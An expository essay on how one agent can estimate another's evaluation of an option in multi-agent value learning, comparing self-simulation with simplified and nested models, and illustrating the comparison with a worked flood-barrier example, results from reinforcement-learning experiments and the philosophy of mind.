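# Estimating other agents' evaluations in multi-agent value learning

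## What an evaluation is and what it takes to estimate one

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements, instead of having programmers write the values in by hand. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey in 2011. Dewey's system would assign a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions, based on its interactions so far, and act on the expected value across the pool. Some recent systems learn something narrower. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations and pairwise comparisons to learn what a given value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it relative to other values.

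Even a single person cares about far more than their behaviour ever shows. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to run from one, so a system that only observes behaviour has to predict that preference.

The gap widens with many people, because the system lacks most people's views on most options. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes "virtual democracy", in which a system learns a model of each voter's preferences and applies a voting rule to the predicted preferences instead of fresh ballots. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists its applications to autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange. A 2025 sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia,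 also in *Generative Social Choice*, treats every possible statement of opinion as a candidate, so nobody can have rated the candidates in advance. A language model uses what each participant has written to predict how much that participant would approve of a newly generated statement.

In each of these designs, one agent, the estimator, has to predict how another agent, the target, would judge an option. An option is an action or policy that agents can judge as better or worse. The estimator might judge the option using its own beliefs and values, build a simplified model of the target, or combine its own judgment with any evidence it has about the target.

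### Credence, utility and evaluation

Expected utility theory supplies the definitions, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, introduces them with a learner driver who is deciding whether to practise for a test. An agent's credence is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a given outcome will follow from an option. Its utility for an outcome is a number for how much it values that outcome, on its own scale. To score "practise", the learner multiplies the utility of practising and passing by the credence in passing after practice, does the same for practising and failing, and adds the two products. The total is the learner's evaluation of the option. For an option *a* and possible states of the world *s*, the general formula is

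V(a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ a) × U(a & s)

where P(s ‖ a) is the agent's credence in *s* on the supposition that it takes option *a*, and U(a & s) is its utility for taking *a* in state *s*. A rational agent, on this theory, picks an option that no other option beats on V.

Now take a town that is considering a flood barrier. Ann believes a flood has probability 0.3, and she values the barrier at +100 if a flood comes and −10 if it does not. Her evaluation is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−10) = 23. Bob believes the probability is 0.1 and values the barrier at +60 and −20, so his evaluation is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (−20) = −12. The utilities measure the gain or loss from building compared with not building, which means that not building scores zero and the sign of the evaluation shows which way each of them leans. "Flood" here means high water in the river, which the barrier makes neither more nor less likely. (Practising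 does change the odds of passing a driving test, hence the supposition in Pettigrew's formula.)

| Utilities | Credence in a flood | Calculation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's (+100, −10) | Ann's, 0.3 | 30 − 7 | +23 |
| Bob's (+60, −20) | Bob's, 0.1 | 6 − 18 | −12 |
| Bob's (+60, −20) | Ann's, 0.3 | 18 − 14 | +4 |
| Ann's (+100, −10) | Bob's, 0.1 | 10 − 9 | +1 |

Ann's and Bob's evaluations differ by 35 points, and how much of that gap comes from their beliefs depends on whose credence changes. The gap shrinks by 16 points if Bob adopts Ann's credence and by 22 if Ann adopts Bob's. These figures differ because credence and utility multiply. Ann's utilities with and without the flood differ by 110 points and Bob's by 80, so the same shift in credence changes Ann's evaluation more. Comparing their evaluations requires a common utility scale, which the example assumes.

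Separating beliefs from values also means taking a side in a philosophical dispute. Constructivists, as Pettigrew calls them, hold that an agent's preferences come first and that credences and utilities are a mathematical way of representing them. Realists hold that credences and utilities are more basic and determine the preferences. Pettigrew sides with the realists, partly because when people deliberate, new evidence seems to change their beliefs, and their preferences change as a result. Asking how Bob would judge the barrier with different beliefs and the same values makes most sense on the realist view.

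*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that alignment research should stop taking expected utility theory for granted. If that is right, an accurate estimate of Bob's −12 is evidence about what matters to Bob, but a poor final goal for an AI system.

### What Bob would say now, and what he would say with Ann's information

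If asked about the barrier today, Bob would answer −12. If he first received Ann's information and his credence in a flood rose to 0.3, he would answer +4. He would then support the barrier, because his credence would be above the tipping point of 0.25, but what he values would not have changed. An estimator that predicts +4 is exactly right if it was supposed to predict Bob's answer after he hears Ann's information, but it is 16 points too high and wrong about his vote if it was supposed to predict his answer today. The two are easy to confuse because "what Bob wants" can mean either.

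Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a closely related distinction between revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, and informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and informed. Revealed preferences have practical advantages: the data are accessible, welfare economists have studied the method at length, and a system that attends to them is less likely to do things that no one wanted. But people sometimes choose what harms them because they do not know its effects, and people who have had little may learn to want little. Informed preferences correct for missing information and bad reasoning, but the system has to filter the preferences it observes, so its conclusions are no longer strictly empirical. Full information also does not correct cruel or self-destructive aims. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward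 Functions* (2024) associates inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, with revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases with informed preferences.

A value learner could reasonably want either. If it has to forecast a referendum on the barrier, or judge whether residents will tolerate the building work, it needs Bob's −12. If it is choosing on Bob's behalf and the flood risk really is 0.3, Bob's values favour building. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it barely affects health, and leaves open whether an AI should help that person smoke.

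Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more firmly that preferences based on misconceptions are a bad target, because the misconceptions are systematic. For instance, people in high-income countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated. They accept that asking people "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" improves on raw feedback, but only partially, since a person's prior beliefs can distort the answer and the method still judges accuracy by preference. They would hold the AI to factual accuracy directly, using calibration tests and forecasting scores. That seems sensible for the credence half of an evaluation, but it doesn't help with the other half, because a learner that wants Bob's +4 still has to find out about his +60 and −20.

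The +4 also depends on the assumptions that Ann's credence is the better supported one and that Bob has no relevant evidence of his own, either of which may be false. Pettigrew describes two historians, Khalid and Lana, working in separate archives. Each has found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory, and each doubts that the other document has been found. Both therefore think the theory improbable, although their combined evidence establishes it. Similarly, if Ann and Bob shared everything they know, they might end up at a credence that neither started with.

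Better information could change Bob's utilities as well. De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things only as a means to something more basic, as a person may value a flu vaccination because they believe it prevents flu. Bob's +60 presumably depends on his belief that the barrier would hold, so an engineer's report could change it. The line between belief and value depends on how the outcomes are described, so an estimator that uses only "flood" and "no flood" will count some of Bob's beliefs as values.

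### Spread and reporting noise

Spread, written τ², is the variance of evaluations between the agents in a population. A homogeneous population has a small spread. Suppose half the town judges the barrier as Ann does and half as Bob does. The mean evaluation is 5.5, every resident is 17.5 points from it, and the spread is 17.5², or about 306. No resident holds the average view. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) draw on the social science literature to argue for representing a society by the value systems of its different groups instead of one aggregate, and this town is a small example of their case.

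People can share values but differ in beliefs, or share beliefs but differ in values. If everyone in the town has Ann's utilities, but half put the flood risk at 0.3 and half at 0.1, their evaluations are 23 and 1, and the spread is 121. (With two outcomes and shared utilities, the spread equals the variance of the credences times the square of the points at stake, here 0.01 × 110².) If everyone puts the risk at 0.3, but half have Ann's utilities and half have Bob's, the evaluations are 23 and 4, and the spread is about 90. A convincing flood survey would end the disagreement in the first case but not the second. *VigiFlood* (2020), a simulation of how residents respond to flood warnings, also separates beliefs from values. Each resident has a subjective estimate of the risk, which may be too high or too low, and a separate threshold for how much risk to tolerate before evacuating.

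People who agree now may disagree once they are better informed. Pettigrew gives the example of a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden. Both prefer Silvio's, Isaak by 2.1 to 1.9 and Jeremy by 3.7 to 2.9. But their tastes differ, and so do their beliefs about that night's menus. Of two possible pairs of menus, Isaak is 90% confident in one and Jeremy is 90% confident in the other. They will disagree as soon as they learn the menus, whichever pair it is. With one pair, Isaak prefers Thai Garden by 10 to 3 and Jeremy prefers Silvio's by 4 to 3. With the other, Isaak prefers Silvio's and Jeremy prefers Thai Garden. An estimator that assumed the two were alike would do well on their current evaluations and badly on their informed ones. When a whole town shares a misconception, the residents' current evaluations can be close to one another but far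 from their better-informed ones.

Reporting noise, written σ², is the variance of the random error in one report or observation of an agent's evaluation. If Bob's evaluation is −12 and he answers −5 one day, the error is +7. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a model of this form for evaluators who rate items on several criteria and then give an overall score, which equals a preference function of the criteria plus independent noise. The noise term also includes differences of opinion between evaluators. That is reasonable when the aim is to estimate one shared preference function, but anyone predicting individuals has to count differences between people as part of the spread and only variation within a person as reporting noise.

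That variation is large enough to matter. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to the same question roughly 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) concludes that we cannot infer from a preference someone expresses once that they would express it again.

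Constant reporting noise would be enough to produce more reversals on harder questions, where evaluations are closer to zero. Suppose the error in each report is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points (σ² = 100). Ann, at 23, would report opposition to the barrier about 1% of the time. Bob, at −12, would report support about 12% of the time. Someone at +4 would report the wrong sign about 34% of the time.

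Some of the instability is systematic. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to settle on simpler decision rules over the sessions, while the changes in others looked random. If a person has really changed their mind, the evaluation to be estimated has changed too, and averaging their old and new answers would obscure this.

Surveying each resident once is not enough to separate spread from noise. If the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the evaluations, the variance of the answers is τ² + σ². In the town split between Ann's view and Bob's, that is about 406, while the spread τ² alone is about 306. Surveying the same people twice solves the problem if their views have not changed in between. Half the average squared difference between a person's two answers estimates σ², and subtracting this from the variance of the answers gives an estimate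 of τ².

### Accuracy, cost and the direction of error

The usual measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the prediction and the target's evaluation, averaged over many cases. *Learning What Evaluators Value* measures estimation error this way, using the underlying preference function rather than the noisy scores as the target. Measured against the noisy scores, even a perfect estimate of Bob's evaluation would have an average squared error of σ². Boehmer and colleagues use a stricter standard for their theoretical guarantees, calling predictions β-accurate if every one, for every participant and statement, is within β of the true utility. For a yes-or-no decision, the sign may matter more than the size of the error. Predicting +4 for Bob's −12 and +39 for Ann's +23 are both off by 16 points, but only the prediction for Bob gets the vote wrong.

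Estimating evaluations takes both people's answers and computation. Asking 10,000 residents about 50 options would take half a million answers, and people tire of answering. The kidney study paid participants $12 an hour for up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Of the 1,227 who passed its attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The method that Boehmer and colleagues propose replaces such questions with computation, but it must predict how each participant not yet represented would evaluate each candidate statement, so the number of predictions grows with both.

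The direction of error is the sign of the prediction minus the target's evaluation. An estimator that is always 16 points too high has the same mean squared error, 256, as one that is 16 points too high half the time and 16 too low the other half. Over a large town, the second estimator's errors mostly cancel, while the first's still average 16 points too high. Comparing the direction of error with the estimator's own view also shows whether the estimator errs towards that view. If Ann is predicting Bob's evaluation of −12, predictions of +4 and −28 are equally far off, but only +4 errs towards her own view.

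## The case for using oneself as the model

An estimator that can judge the flood barrier already has beliefs, values and a way of turning them into a judgment. It can predict Bob's judgment most efficiently by reusing them. Robert Gordon, a philosopher who helped found this view in the 1980s, defends it on grounds of efficiency. A general theory of how minds work takes effort to acquire, space to store and time to apply. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a system would develop a theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in.

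An estimator that assumes everyone judges as it does needs only its own evaluations. For 50 options in a town of 10,000, that means 50 evaluations instead of half a million answers from residents, and the estimator can produce them before anyone has answered a question. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the residents differ from the estimator, and in what respects.

### Simulation theory

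Until the mid-1980s, the standard account of how people predict one another was "theory-theory". It holds that people have a tacit theory of mind, made up of generalisations that link beliefs and desires to actions, and that they apply it much as they apply their everyday understanding of how objects move. In 1986, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people instead predict others by simulating them, and Alvin Goldman defended this view in 1989.

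The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the process step by step. Suppose Ann wants to predict what a friend will do about a lost credit card. She generates pretend beliefs and desires to match her friend's, such as the belief that the card is missing and that a stranger could be spending the money. She then feeds these into her own decision-making system, which she runs "offline", so its output does not control her movements. The output is a decision to ring the bank, which Ann attributes to her friend instead of acting on it herself. The prediction is reliable if the pretend inputs match the friend's real ones and the two decision-making systems work alike.

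To reach the same prediction by theory, Ann would need a general principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives one for the credit card case. Roughly, if a person believes that something bad will happen unless they act, wants to avoid it, and doesn't expect acting to bring anything worse, they will probably act. A simulator doesn't need this principle, because her own thinking already conforms to it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, the best-known critics of simulation theory, dispute that simulation is the simpler account. It does need mechanisms to supply the pretend inputs and keep the output from turning into action.

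Simulation theorists also disagree about how much simulation involves. On Goldman's version, as Gordon describes it, Ann has to notice the simulated decision by introspection, classify it, and then judge that her friend is in the same state. Gordon thinks most of this is wasted effort. He thinks the brain keeps the same inputs when it switches from planning its own actions to interpreting someone else's, and corrects them only when there is a reason to, such as a failed prediction. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the differences. If a man looking at his phone walks into a puddle, an observer removes the fact of the puddle from their simulation of his planning. To attribute a false belief, the observer also has to replace that fact with something untrue.

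Gordon accepts that the number of corrections grows with the differences between people. He argues that humans lived for most of their history in small, close-knit groups whose members agreed on what was dangerous or attractive, so a few minor adjustments were enough. People from distant cultures would require extensive adjustments. His efficiency argument is therefore strongest when people differ little.

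Heal gives simulation a narrower role, using it mainly for states whose contents are rationally connected, such as beliefs, desires and actions, and leaving other things to theory. This role still includes estimating evaluations, because an evaluation follows from credences and utilities by a rule.

### Whose beliefs and whose values

Ann can predict Bob's evaluation by running her own decision process on different inputs. In full projection, she uses her own credences and utilities, so her prediction for Bob is her own +23. In belief projection, she uses her own credences but Bob's utilities. She can also use both Bob's credences and his utilities, keeping only her own process.

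| Ann's method | What she must know about Bob | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | Nothing | +23 | +35 |
| Belief projection | His utilities | +4 | +16 |
| Simulation with both of Bob's inputs | His utilities and his credence | −12 | 0 |

Only full projection takes almost no extra work. The other two methods require facts about Bob that Ann must find, and the case for self-simulation is weaker if finding them is most of the work. But full projection gives every resident the same evaluation, so it predicts a spread of zero however divided the town is.

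Ann could also keep her own utilities and use Bob's credence, which gives +1, an error of 13. If she could learn only Bob's credence or his utilities, his credence would help her slightly more. The classic test of children's understanding of other minds calls for this kind of substitution. A child watches a puppet, Sally, put a toy in one place and leave the room. Another puppet then moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Three-year-olds often name the toy's real location, as full projection would predict. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four.

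A simulation with correct inputs can still give the wrong evaluation if the target's decision process differs from the simulator's. Suppose Bob treats any risk below 15% as zero. He would value the barrier at −20, while Ann's simulation with his exact credence and utilities would still produce −12. The derivations that follow assume that everyone computes expected utility.

### The value part and the belief part

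Let pᵢ and uᵢ be the estimator's credence in an outcome and its utility for that outcome, and let pⱼ and uⱼ be the target's. Assume that both use the same list of outcomes and a common utility scale. The error of full projection is Σpᵢuᵢ − Σpⱼuⱼ. Subtracting and adding Σpᵢuⱼ, which is the prediction that belief projection would make, splits the error in two:

Vᵢ − Vⱼ = Σ pᵢ(uᵢ − uⱼ) + Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ)uⱼ

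The first sum is the value part and the second is the belief part. With Ann as estimator and Bob as target, the value part is 0.3 × (100 − 60) + 0.7 × (−10 + 20) = 12 + 7 = 19. The belief part is 0.2 × 60 + (−0.2) × (−20) = 12 + 4 = 16. They add up to the 35-point difference between Ann's evaluation and Bob's. Belief projection removes the value part and leaves the 16-point belief part.

The belief part has a useful upper limit:

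|Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ)uⱼ| ≤ (max uⱼ − min uⱼ) × ½ Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

The last factor, half the sum of the absolute differences in credence, is the total variation distance between the two sets of beliefs. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. The limit holds because each agent's credences add up to 1, so any credence the estimator adds to some outcomes must come from others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance. At worst, all of it moves between the target's least and most valued outcomes, so each unit moved changes the result by the range of the target's utilities.

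For Ann and Bob, the distance is 0.2 and Bob's utilities range over 80 points, so the limit is 16. The belief part equals this limit, as it always does when there are only two outcomes. With more outcomes, it may be much smaller. For example, if Ann and Bob disagreed only about whether a flood would come in spring or autumn, and Bob did not care which, the belief part would be zero.

Belief projection is therefore accurate whenever the estimator and the target have nearly the same beliefs or the target has little at stake. The value part, however, is an average of the gaps between the two agents' utilities, weighted by the estimator's credences, so it lies between the smallest gap and the largest (10 and 40 in this case) even if the agents agree on every fact.

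The two parts can also have opposite signs. Suppose the estimator has Ann's utilities and a credence of 0.1, while the target has Bob's utilities and a credence of 0.3. Their evaluations are +1 and +4. Full projection is only 3 points too low, because a value part of +13 nearly cancels a belief part of −16. If the estimator now learns the target's utilities and switches to belief projection, it predicts −12, which is 16 points too low and has the wrong sign. Learning more about the target has made the prediction worse. Close agreement between two people's evaluations therefore doesn't guarantee that one can substitute for the other once part of the input changes.

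### Typical and untypical estimators

Suppose the evaluations of an option in a population have mean m and variance τ². An estimator and a target are drawn independently at random from this population, and the estimator uses full projection. If dᵢ and dⱼ are their evaluations' deviations from m, the squared error is (dᵢ − dⱼ)² = dᵢ² + dⱼ² − 2dᵢdⱼ. The first two terms each average τ², and the last averages zero because the draws are independent, so the expected squared error is 2τ².

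In the town split between Ann's view and Bob's, τ² is about 306. Half the time the estimator and the target share a view and the error is zero, and half the time they are 35 points apart. The mean squared error is therefore the average of 0 and 35², which is 612.5, or 2τ². If every resident moved halfway towards the mean, both τ² and the mean squared error would fall to a quarter of their size.

People often predict the evaluations of friends and relatives, who may resemble them more than a random neighbour does. If estimators' and targets' evaluations have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of full projection falls to 2τ²(1 − ρ). Predicting the population mean for everyone has an expected squared error of τ², so full projection is more accurate only when ρ is above one half, but the estimator has to know the mean to use it.

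Now fix the estimator and let only the target vary. If the estimator's own evaluation is Vₑ, the expected squared error is

τ² + (Vₑ − m)²

An estimator at the mean has an expected squared error of τ², half that of a randomly chosen member. An estimator one standard deviation from the mean has an error of 2τ², the same as a random member's, and one farther away does worse. An AI system could be much farther away. For example, if an AI evaluates the barrier at +45.5, which is 40 points above the town's mean, its expected squared error is 306 + 1,600, or about 1,906.

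Making the residents' evaluations more alike would improve their predictions of one another far more than it would improve this AI's predictions. If everyone evaluated the barrier at exactly 5.5, any resident could predict any other perfectly, while the AI's squared error would still be 1,600. The AI's predictions would also be 40 points too high on average, while the errors of randomly chosen residents would cancel out over many pairs. The argument from similarity therefore requires the estimator to belong to the homogeneous population, or at least to judge as its members do.

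### Artificial agents that model others on themselves

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling (SOM), in which an agent infers another player's goal by simulating that player with its own decision process. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the guess to make the other player's actual action more probable. The guess starts out evenly divided among the possible goals, and in most of the experiments the agent adjusted it ten times at each step. The network's weights stay fixed during these adjustments and change only at the end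 of an episode, in response to reward.

The players could see the whole board but did not know each other's goals, so they differed almost entirely in what they wanted. SOM does what belief projection does, except that it has to infer the target's utilities from behaviour. The inference works only if the other player would pursue a given goal in roughly the way the agent would. Without an assumption like this, the same moves could fit many different goals.

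Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three grid games. In the Coin game, each player had a secret colour. Both players gained reward for coins in either player's colour and lost reward for coins in a third colour, so it helped to work out the partner's colour early. SOM agents collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents of three rival designs collected equal numbers of each, even though two of those designs could predict the partner's next action about half the time. In the Recipe game, where players competed for scarce ingredients, SOM won about 75 to 80% of its games against the rival designs. Its lead was smaller in the Door game, where one player has to hold a door open while the other walks through. Each agent had to learn both roles, because an agent cannot simulate a role it has never learned to play.

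Across the three games, SOM agents identified the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. The method reuses the agent's own network to model other players, so it needs no extra parameters. However, it took longer to train than the rival designs because the agent has to backpropagate through that network at every step.

Raileanu and colleagues assumed that the other player is just like the self. They left for future work any cases that break this assumption, such as players with different roles, rewards or available actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, which appeared the same year, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues singled out the assumption that others are functionally identical to oneself, and instead trained a network to model other agents from scratch.

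Bianco and Ognibene combined the two ideas. A network that learns to predict other agents' beliefs needs examples labeled with those beliefs. An observer cannot see what others believe, but it can record its own beliefs. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), a simulated agent searched small maps for a target that it could see only from close by, and updated a probability for each possible location as it searched. A separate network learned from these searches, and from the agent's recorded goals and beliefs, to predict where a searcher was heading. The agent's own decision system supplies the training data but plays no part in the prediction, so this is not simulation in Goldman's or Gordon's sense. Bianco and Ognibene suggest that keeping the decision system and the network separate reduces interference between acting and observing, and may save computation.

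They then tested the network on searchers with a weaker planner than the one it had learned from. These searchers considered 25 samples per decision instead of 250 and took up to four times as long to find the target. After training on 25 maps, the network identified the target 69.45% of the time for searchers like the original and 65.83% of the time for the weaker ones. After training on 120 maps, the figures were 71.47% and 68.5%. With 25 maps, learning to predict beliefs as well as goals added 1.87 percentage points for searchers like the original and 0.83 for the weaker ones. With 120 maps, it made no difference for the weaker ones.

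A loss of three or four points is small, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to generalise from self to others. But the weaker searchers had the same goal and field of view as the original, and differed only in how well they pursued that goal. The experiment therefore tested a difference in the decision process, with the value part of the error held at zero.

In both of these designs, the programmers decided in advance that the agent was a good model of others. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent be uncertain about how similar others are to it. In their theory, an agent assigns credences to whole "universes", each specifying the agent's own policy and its environment, including any other agents. If it gives more credence to universes in which others resemble it, its own actions become evidence about theirs. Agents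 could resemble each other because they share an origin, as when several AIs are copies of one base model, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem.

Suppose an agent does not know whether it is the kind that nearly always cooperates or the kind that nearly always defects, and is equally unsure about another agent. It assigns a credence of 0.45 to both being cooperators, 0.45 to both being defectors, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. It starts out 50% confident that the other will cooperate. After it sees itself cooperate, its confidence rises to about 90%. An agent that treated its own type and the other's as independent would stay at 50%.

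Meulemans and colleagues measure the degree of similarity in a universe by the logarithm of the joint credence divided by the product of the separate credences. An upper bound on the agent's total prediction loss is lower by exactly this amount than for an agent that treats the questions as independent. For a matching pair, the degree of similarity is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, so assuming probable similarity lowers the bound. For a mixed pair, it is log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.32 bits, so the assumption raises the bound. On these bounds, the assumption helps on average only if the agents match more than about 73% of the time.

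They also prove that, averaged over all the universes the agent considers possible, the joint model never predicts worse than the independent one. The average is weighted by the agent's own credences, so the guarantee is only as good as its prior for how common similarity is. They acknowledge that the bounds may be loose, and that a high degree of similarity sometimes doesn't improve prediction at all. They argue, however, that similarity deserves a higher prior, since a universe whose agents share parts of their programs takes less information to describe. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but an AI can't use it to determine whether it resembles the people it is trying to predict.

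The theory has a more controversial use in decision-making. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, and their agent cooperates. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. An estimator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even an agent that defects on causal grounds has good reason to predict that its copy will defect too.

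### The argument from error

Rebecca Saxe's *Against simulation* (2005), a well-known case against simulation theory, starts with a water slide that spirals down and ends above a pool. When asked where an inner tube will go when it leaves the slide, many people wrongly draw a path that keeps curving. Someone who used a scale model might also make mistakes, but these would be scattered evenly around the truth. An error that always goes the same way is a sign of a mistaken theory, and Saxe argues that people's errors about other minds are often of this kind.

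One of Saxe's examples is an experiment with children by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow beads. Both watch someone move a bead, under cover, from the red and green dish into a bag. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult does not. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, the children overwhelmingly say red. They would say green if they were projecting their own belief, and that the adult doesn't know if they were simulating the adult's ignorance. Saxe explains the result by saying that young children have a crude theory that anyone who is ignorant gets things wrong.

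Adults make systematic errors too. They generally overestimate how logically others reason, but they can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. Both partners claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. But each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

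Simulationists can reply that a simulation goes wrong whenever its inputs are wrong, and an observer never has quite the same information as the person observed. Saxe accepts this for the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others share their private knowledge, but not for the beads or the marriages, because it does not explain why the inputs should be wrong in that particular way. If a simulationist adds that people choose the inputs using their beliefs about how minds work, that would explain the errors, but the simulation would then depend on a theory and lose some of its simplicity.

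Stich and Nichols first used errors against simulation theory in the 1990s. They argued that a simulator's general beliefs about psychology should not affect the result, so errors that reflect those beliefs must come from something other than simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about the methods and interpretation of the experiments they relied on. By 2003 Stich and Nichols had partly changed their minds, and proposed that people probably simulate where their predictions are accurate, as with inductive inferences, and use something else where their predictions are inaccurate, as with biased decisions. Saxe rejects this compromise, arguing that a good rough theory is also right most of the time.

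Most of those involved have since settled on some mixture of theory and simulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman allows that theory may help to select the inputs for a simulation, and the argument is now mainly about how much each contributes. Saxe told Gordon in 2020 that she agrees people explain most everyday actions by treating their own view of the facts, and of what is good, as shared. She sees explanations that cite what someone believed or wanted as corrections to that default.

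Saxe's argument is about how people actually make predictions, and it does not show that they would do worse by simulating. In the marriage study, husbands and wives would have predicted their spouse's answers more accurately if they had assumed that the spouse would answer as even-handedly as they had, instead of relying on a theory of human selfishness. The children would also have been right about the beads if they had imagined watching without knowing the colour. The argument does undermine the claim that self-simulation needs no theory of minds. An estimator that goes beyond full projection has to decide which of its own beliefs and values to replace for each target, and it cannot learn this from its own decision process.

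## The case for simplified models of other agents

An estimator that differs from its target cannot remove the difference by simulating itself more carefully. The AI that evaluates the flood barrier at +45.5 has a mean squared error of about 1,906 when it predicts that figure for everyone in Ann and Bob's town, however carefully it calculated the figure. Predicting the town's average for everyone takes one number and cuts the error to about 306. Sorting the residents into those who judge like Ann and those who judge like Bob takes two numbers and a label for each resident, and reduces the error to zero if the labels are right.

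A simplified model is a separate, reduced description of a target's beliefs and values. The farther the estimator's evaluation is from the population average, the cruder such a model can be and still beat full projection. Some simplification is also unavoidable, because exact models of agents who model one another quickly become too large to compute.

### Exact nested modelling and its cost

The theoretical ideal is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent in a world it cannot fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) uses the example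 of a player who faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the prize's door gives 10. On each turn the player can open a door or listen for a growl, for a reward of −1. The player hears the growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one turn left, the player should open a door only if they are at least 90% sure the tiger is behind the other one.

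In the two-player version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one, which makes earlier growls worthless as evidence. An agent using an ordinary POMDP can only treat the other player as noise, such as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens, so it can never learn that this particular player is cautious. An interactive POMDP includes a model of the other player in the state, so the agent has credences about the tiger and about the other player's beliefs, preferences and abilities. To update these credences, the agent has to work out what the other player would do under each candidate model, what that player would then hear, and how that player's beliefs would change.

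Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build these beliefs in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, which include "what she thinks I think". In the town, nesting matters for any option whose outcome depends on other people's choices. For example, suppose the council will build the barrier only once enough residents have pledged money. Bob's evaluation of pledging then depends on what he expects Ann to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him.

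The computation required grows exponentially with depth. If the agent considers M candidate models at each level, then solving the problem at depth *l* requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about 1,000 POMDPs at depth three and 100,000 at depth five. Each POMDP is hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every case with an unlimited planning horizon. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains how inference and planning depend on each other. To infer another agent's goal from its behaviour, an agent has to plan from that agent's position, and to plan its own actions, it has to simulate how they would change the other agent's beliefs.

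The number of agents matters even more, because the agent needs a credence for every combination of models. With two possible positions for the tiger and ten models for each other player, there are 20 combinations with one other player and 200,000 with five. For the other 9,999 residents of the town, there would be 2 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Zeng and Doshi (2014) emphasise in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* that the list of models also grows over time. A player's beliefs depend on what it has heard, and in the two-player tiger game it can hear six combinations of growls, door creaks and silence each turn, so one candidate model can turn into six after one turn and 36 after two.

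More computing power would not make models of other agents perfect. An agent that reasons to a finite depth can fail to predict one that reasons further. Unlimited depth leads to self-reference, because a complete model of the other agent would have to include that agent's model of the agent doing the modeling.

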